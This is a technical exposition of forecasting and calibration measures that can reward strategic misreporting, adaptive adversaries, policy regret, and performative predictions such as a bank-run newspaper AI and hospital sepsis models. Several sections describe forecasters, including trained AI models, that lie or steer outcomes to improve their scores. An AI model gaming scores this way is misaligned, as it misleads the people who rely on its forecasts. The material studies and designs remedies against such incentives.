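The three-round blocks produce every gap in the table except the last, which is for U-calibration. That example has fair coins in the first half and certain 1s in the second. The strategic reporter says 62.5% for all the coins, which is too high, keeps saying it for the certain 1s until the errors balance, and then switches to 100%.

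Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score have no gap in these settings, but they don't measure calibration alone. On T fair coin tosses, a reporter who correctly says 50% every time gets a Brier total of T/4, a quarter of the worst possible total. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that is *complete*, meaning that the error per round shrinks toward zero for accurate reports, and *sound*, meaning that it doesn't for systematically wrong ones. Proper scores are sound, but the coin example shows that they are not complete.

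### Scoring a random half of the record

Their solution is to leave the reporter uncertain about which errors will count. For each round, the examiner tosses a coin to decide whether to keep it, and then computes the smooth calibration error on the rounds kept. The *subsampled smooth calibration error*, or SSCE, is the average result over all possible selections:

SSCE = E_S[smooth calibration error on the rounds in S],

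where S is equally likely to be any subset of the rounds.

In the three-round blocks, this completely removes the advantage of lying. The truthful reporter has one error per block, which is +½ or −½ with equal probability, and the examiner keeps it half the time. A block therefore adds 0 with probability ½, and +½ or −½ with probability ¼ each. The strategic reporter has one error of +½ and one of −½ in each block. Half the time the examiner keeps both or neither, which adds 0, and otherwise it keeps just one. This gives the same probabilities as for the truthful reporter, so over 300 rounds both reporters have an expected SSCE of about 2.8.

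The general result is weaker. Let V be the sum of p(1 − p) over all rounds, where p is the true probability in each round. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that the truthful reporter's expected SSCE is at most a constant times the expected value of √V (with an adjustment when V is below 1). They also prove that every strategy's expected SSCE is at least a smaller constant times the same quantity. In each round, the outcome differs from any report by at least ½ with probability at least p(1 − p). After N such errors, the random selection alone makes the total error vary by about √N, and the reporter can't cancel errors without knowing which ones the examiner will keep.

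So a lie can still reduce the score by some fixed proportion, but not from √T to zero. SSCE also keeps the main attraction of smooth calibration error, because a forecaster can hold it to about √T against an adversary who reacts to past forecasts. Adding √T to everyone's smooth calibration error would be an easier way to limit the benefit of lying to a fixed proportion, but someone who correctly predicted every outcome with certainty would then get √T instead of zero.

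### Protecting people who act on the reports

SSCE gives no useful guarantee to someone who relies on the reports, such as a commuter who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. If U-calibration error is small, however, anyone who acts on the reports does nearly as well as they would have done by acting on the best single probability chosen in hindsight. But *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (Qiao and Zhao, 2025) shows that U-calibration error rewards reporters for exaggerating their uncertainty, and that random subsampling doesn't fix this.

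They propose *step calibration error*, which adds up the errors of all reports at or below some threshold α and takes the worst threshold:

step calibration error = max over α of |Σ (yₜ − rₜ)|, summed over rounds with rₜ ≤ α.

The version that scores random subsets protects decision makers and, for independent events, is truthful up to a constant factor. Qiao and Zhao prove that these two aims conflict when later probabilities can depend on earlier outcomes. Suppose a measure protects every decision maker and assigns an error of at most about √T to someone who correctly reports 50% on T fair coin flips. Then, on some sequence, a truthful reporter has an error of about T, while a strategic reporter can keep the error to at most about √T.

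The conflict comes from sharp thresholds. The commuter acts differently at 49.9% and 50.1%, so a measure that protects the commuter must also jump between those numbers, and a reporter can exploit the jump. Qiao and Zhao therefore study a setting where random noise blurs each true probability, so nobody can place it exactly on a threshold. With noise of size c, the subsampled measure is truthful up to a factor of about √log(1/c), plus a term that grows only as a power of log(T/c).

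### An exactly truthful measure for batches

If the reporter must submit all the reports before any outcome appears, exact truthfulness is possible. The measure of Hartline and colleagues, *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB), splits the reports at a random boundary q between 0 and 1. It squares the total error in each bin, adds the squares, divides by T², and averages over all values of q:

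ATB = E_q[(Σ_{r<q} (r − y))² + (Σ_{r≥q} (r − y))²] / T².

To see why honesty is optimal, take any bin and let p be the true probability of each event in it. If the outcomes are independent, the expected square of the bin's total error is

(Σ (r − p))² + Σ p(1 − p).

When we add the two bins, the last term becomes the sum of p(1 − p) over all T events, wherever the boundary lies, so the reporter can't change it. The other term is zero when every report equals the true probability, so no other set of reports has a lower expected penalty.

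Truthful reports reach this minimum, but so can reports that hide information. If the 100 patients have an average risk of exactly 50%, the doctor who says 50% for everyone expects the same ATB, about 0.0024, as the doctor who reports each patient's risk. ATB removes the reward for hiding information but, unlike the Brier score, doesn't reward revealing it. The expected Brier penalty is 0.241 for the detailed reports and 0.25 for the uniform ones.

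The proof also requires that the reports don't depend on the outcomes, but in a sequence they can. On the three-round blocks, the truthful reporter expects a positive ATB, while the strategic reporter again gets zero.

### Why exact truthfulness fails in sequences

In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (August 2026), Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved that no measure can fix this completely. Any complete and sound measure of sequential reports rewards some lie, even when all the events are independent. They use slightly stronger definitions of complete and sound than Haghtalab and colleagues did, but extend the result to the weaker ones in an appendix. Two manuscripts by Dewasurendra independently reached related results, but these require truthfulness for events that may depend on one another, which is harder to achieve.

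The idea is easiest to see for a measure that ignores the order of the rounds. Suppose ten fair coin tosses are followed by ten outcomes that are certain to be 1. All ten tosses give 0 with probability 1/1,024. A truthful reporter then has ten reports of 50%, all followed by 0, and ten correct reports of 100%, so the record looks badly calibrated. A strategic reporter who sees the ten 0s can keep reporting 50% for the remaining rounds. That record has twenty reports of 50% with ten 0s and ten 1s, so it looks perfectly calibrated. With enough rounds, any complete and sound measure of this type must give the second record the lower error. The strategic reporter tells the truth in all other cases, so its expected error is lower.

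For measures that take account of order, Gokul and colleagues compare two ways of producing a record from fair coin tosses. In the calibrated one, every report is 50%. In the miscalibrated one, the report is 50% when the outcome is 0 and 100% when it is 1, as if someone had filled in the reports afterward. Over enough rounds, a complete and sound measure must give the calibrated record a lower expected error. The proof then goes as follows:

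1. Start with the calibrated record and switch the rounds to the miscalibrated method one at a time, from first to last. The expected error rises overall, so it must rise at some switch, say in round m.
2. That switch changes only one thing. When the outcome of round m is 1, the report becomes 100% instead of 50%.
3. So there is at least one history of the earlier rounds after which the measure gives a lower expected error for saying 50% about an outcome of 1, with fair coins still to come.
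4. Build a forecasting problem in which this history can occur. The earlier events are fair coins or certain 1s, to match the history, the event in round m is a certain 1, and all later events are fair coins.
5. A reporter who says 50% in round m after exactly that history, and tells the truth in all other cases, beats the truthful reporter.

The expected gain from this lie can be tiny, because it depends on a history that may be extremely rare. With fair coins and 100 rounds, the proof guarantees only about 3 × 10⁻³² times the difference in expected error between the two records.

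Gokul and colleagues also show how to come very close to exact truthfulness. They take the smooth calibration error per round, subtract an allowance for bad luck, count any negative result as zero, and add a small multiple of the average Brier score:

score = max(smooth calibration error − τ, 0) + λ × average Brier score.

A truthful reporter rarely exceeds the allowance τ by chance, so the first term is almost always zero. Lying can't reduce the expected Brier score when the outcomes don't depend on the reports. One version sets both τ and λ to T^(−1/4). For long enough records, a truthful reporter's expected score is then at most 1 + exp(−√T/64) times the best possible. If a million rounds is long enough, the excess is less than one part in five million.

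The allowance makes the measure insensitive to small errors. At a million rounds τ is about 0.03, so the error of someone who always says 52% about a fair coin falls below it. Only the Brier term reflects the error, and it rises by about 0.00001.

### An examiner who threatens the reporter

All these results assume that the outcomes don't depend on the reports. Haghtalab and colleagues also consider a case where they do. The first outcome is a fair coin toss. If the reporter says exactly 0% in round one, every later outcome is 0. Otherwise, every later outcome is also a fair coin toss. The reporter knows these rules.

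A truthful report exists in every round. The first report has no effect on the first outcome, so the truthful number is 50%, and it remains 50% for all the later tosses. Over 100 rounds, the expected penalties are:

| Measure, total over 100 rounds | Truthful reports | Always saying 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 25 | 0.5 |
| Calibration error | about 4 | 0.5 |
| SSCE | about 2.8 | 0.25 |

Someone who always says 0% is lying only in round one, since 0% is the correct probability from then on. The lie raises the expected Brier penalty in that round from 0.25 to 0.5, but lowers the total penalty over the next 99 rounds by 24.75.

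The truthful reporter here is still calibrated in the long run, by Dawid's theorem. It scores worse because honest reports lead to harder questions, which raise the refinement part of the Brier score.

The Brier score is proper, but that protects only the answer to a single question. If r is the first report, the expected total is

(r − ½)² + ¼ + L(r),

where L(r) is the lowest expected penalty for the remaining 99 rounds. Properness means that the first part is smallest at r = ½. It implies nothing about L(r), which is 0 when r = 0 and 24.75 otherwise.

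The logarithmic score removes the incentive to lie to this particular examiner, because a report of 0% brings an infinite penalty if the first toss gives 1. The incentive returns if the examiner relaxes the condition slightly, so that any first report of 1% or less makes the later outcomes 0. Saying 1% first and telling the truth afterward then gives an expected total penalty of about 2.3, compared with 69.3 for truthful reports throughout.

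Haghtalab and colleagues conclude that no natural calibration measure is likely to be truthful against every adaptive adversary. They call this particular adversary "highly contrived" and suggest looking for reasonable limits on how an adversary can react. The objection has merit, since hardly any real examiner can make all future events certain, let alone do so in response to one exact number.

A less extreme examiner can create the same incentive just by choosing questions. Suppose an examiner has a hard topic, where every event has a 50% chance, and an easy one, where every event has a 95% chance. The exam has 100 questions and starts with the hard topic. After a report between 40% and 60%, the examiner asks about the hard topic next, to explore what the student doesn't know. After any other report, the examiner asks about the easy topic. A truthful student says 50% every time and expects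 a Brier total of 25. A student who says 39% to the first question worsens their expected score on it by 0.012, but can then answer 99 easy questions truthfully and expect a total of about 5.

### Policy regret

To measure how much a reporter loses in such cases, we have to consider what the examiner would have done if the reports had been different. The usual measure of performance in machine learning, *regret*, leaves this out. It is the difference between a learner's total loss over a series of actions and the total loss of the best fixed action, *given the situations the learner actually faced*.

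Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that this comparison makes little sense when an adversary reacts to the learner, because it describes a learner who secretly plays one sequence of actions while the adversary responds to another. A learner could even get low regret by finding an action that makes the adversary punish every choice equally, so that no alternative looks better.

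They propose *policy regret* instead. Let fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) be the loss in round t, which can depend on all the actions so far, and let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's actual actions. Then

policy regret = E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ)] − min over y of Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y).

The second sum is the loss the learner would have suffered by choosing y from the start, including the adversary's reaction to that choice.

For the threatening examiner, the action is the report and the loss is the expected Brier penalty. The truthful reporter's ordinary regret over 100 rounds is zero, because no fixed number beats 50% on the coin tosses they faced. Their policy regret is 25 − 0.5 = 24.5, because someone who had said 0% from the start would have avoided the later tosses. Low policy regret is therefore no sign of honesty, since a reporter can achieve it against this examiner only by lying in round one.

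Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the reporter knows the examiner's rules. A learner that has to discover them can do badly whatever strategy it uses. Arora and colleagues prove that for every learner there is an adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to T. The adversary picks an action y that the learner chooses in round one with probability p > 0. If the learner chooses y, its loss is 1 in every later round, whatever it does then. Otherwise, its loss is 0 in every later round. The learner's expected loss is therefore p(T − 1), while always choosing any one action other than y would have led to no loss. The learner's ordinary regret is again zero.

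Learning is possible if the adversary's memory is limited to the last m actions. Arora and colleagues make ordinary learning algorithms repeat each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The adversary may still be reacting to earlier actions in the first m rounds, but after that it reacts as it would if the learner had always played the current action. The algorithm then treats the average loss over the batch as the loss from a single round.

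If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(J) after J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches mean fewer contaminated rounds but also fewer chances to learn. In the standard case, where R(J) grows like √J, the best batch length is about T^(1/3), and the policy regret grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this means batches of 100 rounds and an average policy regret of 0.01 per round. A reporter facing an examiner who looks only at the last five answers could in principle compare a few reporting rules this way, by trying each for a long stretch.

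Arora and colleagues didn't know whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. Later work showed that learners who see only their own losses can't generally improve on it, even if the adversary reacts only by adding a loss when they switch actions. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2014), in *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, found the same limit when the loss is the larger of two values, one for the current action and one for the previous action. When the loss is a weighted sum of the two values, policy regret can fall to about √T. They also point out that a learner can achieve √T against any adversary with a fixed memory if the learner finds out after each round how the adversary would have acted after every other history. An examiner who publishes the rule for choosing questions gives the reporter this kind of information.

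Low policy regret and low ordinary regret can even be incompatible. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a game in which the player's payoff depends on the previous two actions. If they were the same, repeating that action earns ½ and switching earns 1. If they differed, the player earns nothing. The best plan is to repeat one action forever and earn ½ per round, but this plan has high ordinary regret because in each round a switch would have earned 1. The conflict disappears if the opponent pursues its own interests instead of trying to harm the player, and both sides use learning methods that change only slightly in response to the latest moves.

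Research in 2026 has replaced or supplemented the limit on memory with other restrictions. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* considers opponents who remember the whole game and compares the learner with strategies that can change over time.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) also allows unlimited memory, but caps the total size of the adversary's reactions at about √T. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, studies games in which the learner sees only part of the situation. The adversary has limited memory and must respond smoothly, meaning that a small change in the learner's strategy causes only a small change in the response. Policy regret then grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can achieve a slower rate. The method also works if the adversary never forgets completely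 but gives old behavior geometrically less weight. The threatening examiner violates both the memory and smoothness conditions, because the difference between 0% and 0.001% in round one decides every later outcome, however long the exam lasts.

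## A forecast that changes the event it describes

The threatening examiner used an early report to decide how later questions would turn out. A published forecast can also change the event it describes, as in the snow game. Depositors, voters and investors react to forecasts, but usually more gradually than the snow adversary, and without trying to prove anyone wrong. Researchers call a forecast *performative* if publishing it changes the probability of the event. A performative forecast that is still correct after publication is a *fixed point*.

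### A bank run with three truthful forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes the probability p, the run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

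The product is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so these three forecasts are fixed points. Any other forecast becomes wrong once it is published. Publishing a forecast of 30%, for example, makes the probability of a run about 25%.

All three fixed points are truthful, so the newspaper can't choose between forecasting 10% and 90% on honesty alone, although the choice would matter a great deal to the bank's customers. Some forecasts do score better than others. The table uses the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the Brier penalty, so higher is better.

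| Published forecast | Chance of a run afterward | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% (fixed point) | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% (fixed point) | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% (fixed point) | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. The announcement makes a run about 95% likely, so it overstates the probability by only about 5 percentage points, but a run becomes more than nine times as likely as it would be under the honest forecast of 10%. The logarithmic score rules out a forecast of 100%, but its best forecast is still about 97%, which makes a run about 94% likely.

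### Why the best-scoring report is rarely true

When the event has probability f(p), the earlier formula for the expected Brier penalty becomes

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The forecaster can now reduce the second part, which reflects how unpredictable the event is, by pushing the event toward certainty.

The first part, the penalty for falsehood, is zero at a fixed point and grows only with the square of a small lie. The second part, the unpredictability, changes in proportion to the lie, at the rate f′(p)(1 − 2p), where f′ is the slope of f. If the newspaper prints 9% instead of 10%, the penalty rises by 0.00004, while the unpredictability falls by about 0.003. A truthful report between 0% and 100% can therefore be the best one only if the slope is zero there or the report is 50%.

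Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version for every smooth, strictly proper score. If the public's response f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, then with probability one no fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% gets the best score. Certainty is an exception, since an announcement that made a run completely certain would be true and get a perfect score.

The same algebra limits how false the best report can be. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives

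p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½).

If changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the chance of the event by at most L points, the best-scoring report differs from the resulting chance by at most L/2. If L is also below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best-scoring report lies within L/(2(1 − L)) of it. For L = 0.1, these limits are 5 and about 5.6 percentage points. With the logarithmic score, the first limit tightens to about 0.22L, or 2.2 points for L = 0.1.

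In simulations with straight-line responses, the error under the quadratic score reached the L/2 limit for slopes up to 0.5. With a fixed point of 80% and a slope of 0.3, for example, the report with the best expected score is 100%, although the event then happens only 86% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random responses with five possible outcomes. They measured error as the square root of the summed squared differences between the reported and actual probabilities. The average error was 0.10 and the median was 0.076. Because the responses weren't modeled on any real public, the simulation shows that modest influence can produce sizable errors, but not how often it does.

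### Changing the score

For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a different score that penalizes a small misstatement in proportion to e^(Kp), where p is the true probability. The error is then at most L/K, so a designer who knows L can make it as small as desired by choosing a large enough K.

The drawback of this score is that the stakes vary enormously with the true probability. Keeping the error within one percentage point when L = 1 requires K = 100. A small misstatement then lowers the expected score about 17 million times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A human forecaster would have little reason to care about events near 50%, and an AI trained on this score might learn to predict them badly. The paper proves that every score with comparable precision has stakes that vary exponentially.

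This score also still favors one fixed point over the others. In the bank run, it favors a forecast close to 90%, while its mirror image favors one close to 10%, so whoever picks the formula also decides whether the bank is likely to fail.

With three or more outcomes, even an extreme scoring rule can't make the error arbitrarily small. Suppose the newspaper forecasts the probabilities of no run, a limited run and a collapse. Many combinations of these probabilities are equally predictable, so they earn an honest forecaster the same expected score, and they form curves in the space of possible forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a public that becomes more predictable as the forecast moves along such a curve, away from the truth. The forecaster then gains by lying under any scoring rule, and for small L the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to L.

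### Finding a truthful forecast

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because public predictions can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, as well as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to show that correct public forecasts can exist. For a yes-or-no event, the chance can't be below 0% after a forecast of 0%, or above 100% after a forecast of 100%. If f has no jumps, its graph must therefore meet the line f(p) = p, and a forecast at that point is correct. The snow adversary avoids this only because its response jumps at 50%.

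These proofs don't show how to find the forecast when nobody knows f. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can find it efficiently by trial and error. The forecaster runs a method such as defensive forecasting for n rounds, publishing a forecast and observing the outcome in each. Each round yields a slightly different forecasting rule. For every new case, the forecaster then uses one of these n rules, picked at random.

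The resulting forecasts are approximately calibrated, even within groups that share known features such as age or smoking history, and the error shrinks like 1/√n. This holds even if the response to a forecast has jumps, as it would if a school gave extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating was below some cutoff.

Perdomo warns, however, that such forecasts can be nearly worthless. Suppose a forecast of p makes the chance of an event p + 0.01 if p is 50% or less, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated. But the event then happens about half the time after either forecast, so the forecasts explain almost none of the variation in outcomes and the Brier penalty is about 0.25. Always forecasting 0%, or always forecasting 100%, would have made the event almost perfectly predictable,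 with a penalty of 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should actively steer events, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues treat steering as the danger. The disagreement is mainly about what the score represents. If the event is a recovery from illness and the score rewards recovery, everyone wants the forecaster to steer. A pure accuracy score doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good, so it rewards steering toward whichever outcome is easier to make predictable, whether that is a recovery or a bank run.

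### Forecasts for each possible response

One remedy is to give a separate probability for each way people might respond. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use Covid-19 as an example. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents an outbreak that would otherwise be certain. No single probability can then be right, but the forecaster can give a 100% chance without distancing and a 0% chance with it, and both remain correct whatever the officials do.

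Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things influence which, a correct forecast is guaranteed only when the conditions cover every route by which the forecast affects the event. This is difficult for the bank run, because the forecast affects it through thousands of depositors. The conditions would have to specify how many withdraw their money, which comes close to specifying whether there is a run.

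If the conditions are too vague, the forecast can still have some influence on the outcome. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant but doesn't say which dish they would order, so the forecast can still affect their choice of dish.

Even when forecasts have the right conditions, scoring them is a problem because people read them before choosing which condition comes about. In a 2010 example from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, plan A has a 50% chance of success, plan B has a 25% chance, and the decision maker picks the plan with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster gets plan A and an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely says 20% for plan A and correctly says 25% for plan B gets plan B and an expected penalty of only 0.19, and the false forecast isn't scored because plan A isn't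 tried.

Under mild assumptions, Boeken and colleagues prove that when decision makers can choose the condition in any way they like, no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards truthful forecasts, even for the condition they choose. For example, suppose an event has a 50% chance under condition A and is certain under condition B, and the decision maker picks B only if the forecast for B is exactly 90%. The truthful forecast of 100% for B leads to A and an expected penalty of 0.25, while the false forecast of 90% leads to B and a penalty of 0.01. This decision maker is as contrived as the threatening examiner, but a rule meant to work for every decision maker has to work for this one too.

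There are ways around the theorem, and each requires something extra from the person who asks for the forecast.

- **Pay for good results.** The forecaster receives the decision maker's actual benefit plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two plans, so that it never pays to recommend a worse one. In the example with two plans, let success be worth 1 and let the bonus be 0.2 times (1 minus the Brier penalty). Honesty then earns 0.65 on average and the lie earns about 0.41. But the decision maker has to put a number on every outcome, and anyone who could do that for all of society's concerns would have less need of a pure forecaster.
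- **Score only the falsehood.** The examiner estimates the unpredictable part of the Brier penalty and subtracts it, leaving (p − f(p))². In the bank run all three fixed points then get a perfect score, and a forecast of 100% does not. The estimate requires at least two outcomes under the same forecast and condition, so it can't grade a forecast about a single bank. And like averaged two-bin calibration error, this score gives the forecaster no reason to reveal differences between cases.
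- **Choose at random.** If every plan has some chance of being picked, the examiner can divide each score by the probability of the plan that was picked, which makes up for the plans people rarely try. The decision maker must then sometimes carry out a plan that looks terrible.

### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson proposes a remedy in which two forecasters answer the same conditional questions and each receives their own accuracy score minus the other's. If one of them steers the decision maker toward an event that is easier to predict, it is easier for both, so the difference between their scores doesn't improve. The remedy needs neither a numerical value for every outcome nor random choices.

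Suppose the decision maker choosing between plans A and B now goes by the more optimistic forecast for each plan. If both forecasters falsely say 20% for plan A, the decision maker picks plan B and the forecasters tie. But either forecaster could do better by honestly saying 50% for plan A. The decision maker would then pick plan A, and the honest forecaster would expect a Brier penalty of 0.25 against the rival's 0.34. Overstating plan B fails too. If one forecaster says 90% for it, the decision maker picks it, and a rival who says 25% wins easily.

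Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing their answers, the decision maker picks the best plan and both forecasts for that plan are true. Forecasts for rejected plans may be somewhat false. Hudson also proves that, among scores that treat all outcomes, plans and forecasters alike, only zero-sum scores can achieve this result. An AI trained some other way is therefore unlikely to develop this kind of honesty by accident.

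The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, a forecaster can again gain by steering the decision. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success, and the rival correctly says so but gives plan B a 0% chance when its true chance is 40%. A better-informed forecaster can report 51% for plan B so that the decision maker picks it. On plan B, this forecaster is off by 11 points and the rival by 40, which gives the better-informed one an expected advantage of about 0.15. If it had reported honestly, the decision maker would have picked plan A and the two forecasters would have tied. Hudson leaves the case of unequal knowledge to future work.

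The paper's experiments used a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately let the AI models account for how their forecasts would affect the decision. Models trained on their own accuracy became very good at predicting the outcome of whichever action the decision maker chose, because they influenced the choice. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's benefit stopped growing. With zero-sum training, both kept improving.

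Zero-sum training also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer. It worked best when the competing forecasts came from two slightly different versions of the same model. This setup outperformed training that only removed the incentive to steer, possibly because it led the decision maker to try a wider range of actions.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can't influence anyone who never sees it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this fact to design what they call a *counterfactual oracle*. Each forecast has a small random chance of being sealed. If it is sealed, nobody reads it, and an automatic system scores the forecast once the outcome is known. Otherwise people read the forecast, but the forecaster gets no score.

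Only sealed forecasts are scored, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability of the event *given that nobody reads the forecast*. That probability doesn't depend on the report, so the usual proof that a proper score rewards honesty applies again.

The drawback is that this answer assumes no forecast is published, but people read it after it has been published. Suppose the bank would have a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper published nothing. The forecaster reports 20%, but once readers see this number, the chance falls to about 16%.

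Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the problem with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the network's forecast is public, a company earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, the network learns to predict 6, and the company then earns 7.8. Only a public forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero only for sealed forecasts. *Contest*, a call for questions to put to such systems, acknowledges that the answers are about a world we don't live in.

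Learning is also slow. If 1% of forecasts are sealed, the forecaster needs 100,000 forecasts to get 1,000 scores, and people go without an answer in each of those 1,000 cases. They may be tempted to rephrase the question and ask again. Hudson and Treutlein point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the second answer will probably be much the same as the sealed one, so the sealed forecast influences events after all.

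Sealing can also fail to prevent fixed points when there are several forecasters. Hudson and Treutlein imagine that two AI companies each ask their own system about semiconductor prices. Each system predicts as if nobody will read its own forecast but people will read the other system's. If the first system's forecast would change prices, the second predicts the changed prices, and the first then has to take the second's forecast into account. The two can settle only on a fixed point.

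### Training that ignores the forecast's influence

The last remedy allows fixed points but removes the incentive to choose among them. The forecaster adjusts each report to match what happened, without considering how the report affected the outcome. A report is *stable* if no other report would have scored better on the outcomes that followed it. Under any strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points.

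In the simplest version, the newspaper sets each new forecast to the chance that the event had under the previous one. If it starts at 30%, its next forecasts are about 25%, 20%, 15% and 13%, and they approach 10%. If it starts at 70%, they rise toward 90%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable, so forecasts that start at 59% fall toward 10%, and forecasts that start at 61% rise toward 90%. The bank's chance of survival now depends on the starting forecast instead of the score.

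Machine-learning engineers usually adjust a model in small steps instead. To reduce the expected Brier penalty as fast as possible, a step would have to be proportional to

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1).

The first term moves the report toward the truth, and the second moves it toward reports that make the event more predictable. Training on individual outcomes as they occur leaves out the second term because it treats each outcome as unaffected by the report. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under the usual scores, this training can settle only at fixed points. They also show that it converges to a nearby fixed point if the response there is weak enough.

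The difference between ordinary regret and policy regret also matters here. Ordinary regret takes the outcomes as given, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a forecaster's average ordinary regret goes to zero exactly when the average prediction error does. A forecaster who minimizes policy regret would have to find the best-scoring report, which in the bank run means announcing that a run is certain. Taking the outcomes as given made ordinary regret misleading for the threatening examiner, but it is an advantage here.

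Stability has limits too. Against the snow adversary, replacing each forecast with the chance it produced never settles, because it amounts to forecasting yesterday's weather. A trained model may also behave differently on new kinds of questions, for example if all its training data came from a time when nobody read its forecasts.

Steering can also return through the choice of training method. Some methods try different forecasts and keep the ones that scored best, and models trained this way learn to steer. The same can happen when each model ignores its own influence but a company trains many of them and keeps the one with the best record, because a model that happens to make events more predictable will tend to have a better record.

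## A hospital warning that prevents what it predicts

A forecast of a bank run can help cause the run, but a hospital forecast usually makes the predicted event less likely, because doctors use it to prevent that event. A computer model might estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A high estimate sets off an alarm, and staff intervene before the patient gets worse. If they succeed, fewer patients develop sepsis than the model predicted.

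### A correct model with a bad record

Suppose a hundred patients each have a 40% risk of a dangerous complication if nobody treats them, and a model correctly estimates that risk. Any estimate above 30% sets off an alarm that prompts staff to treat the patient, which halves the risk. About 20 patients then have the complication. To anyone who compares the forecasts with the outcomes, the model will appear to overestimate the risk by 20 percentage points.

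The hospital might retrain the model on these records, in which such patients have a 20% risk. The new version predicts 20%, so the alarm no longer goes off, nobody treats the patients, and 40 of them have the complication. If the hospital retrains the model again, the forecast returns to 40%.

| Version | Forecast | Alarm | Complications per 100 patients | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, tested before use | 40% | No | 40 | 0.24 |
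| Original, in use | 40% | Yes | 20 | 0.20 |
| Retrained once | 20% | No | 40 | 0.28 |
| Retrained twice | 40% | Yes | 20 | 0.20 |

No single forecast would be correct here. Any forecast above 30% leads to a risk of 20%, and any lower one leads to a risk of 40%, so there is no fixed point. The snow adversary's response had a similar jump, although nobody in this hospital wants to prove the model wrong. The Brier score doesn't solve the problem. It is lowest, at about 0.17, for a forecast of 31%, which is barely enough to set off the alarm and is not the patients' risk with or without treatment.

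In *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019), Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described the general problem. They argued that the better a model and the treatments it prompts work, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

### What repeated retraining does

Doctors often respond more gradually than this alarm does. Suppose patients get more care as the forecast r rises, so that their risk becomes 0.4 × (1 − r). Repeated retraining then gives forecasts of 40%, 24%, 30%, 28% and 29%, which settle at about 28.6%. That forecast is correct given the care it prompts. But about 28.6% of patients now have the complication, compared with 24% under the original forecast of 40%, because a lower forecast brings less care.

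*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyzes such sequences mathematically. It assumes that a higher score always brings more treatment and that each round starts with new patients. If the response is weak enough, the scores converge to a fixed point like this one. If each point added to the score around that value lowers the risk by more than a point, the scores end up alternating between two numbers. Even when the scores converge, the hospital could generally achieve fewer events for the same cost. The paper also shows that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse observed performance, so a hospital might reject the better model.

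Retraining can also distort what a model learns about particular causes. In one of their examples, a score correctly identifies a drug as dangerous, and doctors take patients off it. If analysts then fit a new score to the original prescriptions and the later outcomes, the drug looks safer than it is.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), estimated the size of such effects using real records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated the use of the models, varying how often clinicians followed them and how well the treatments worked. They set each model's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the patients who had the event, and measured its specificity, the share of the other patients it did not flag. After one retraining, the specificity of a model that predicted deaths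 fell by between 9% and 39%.

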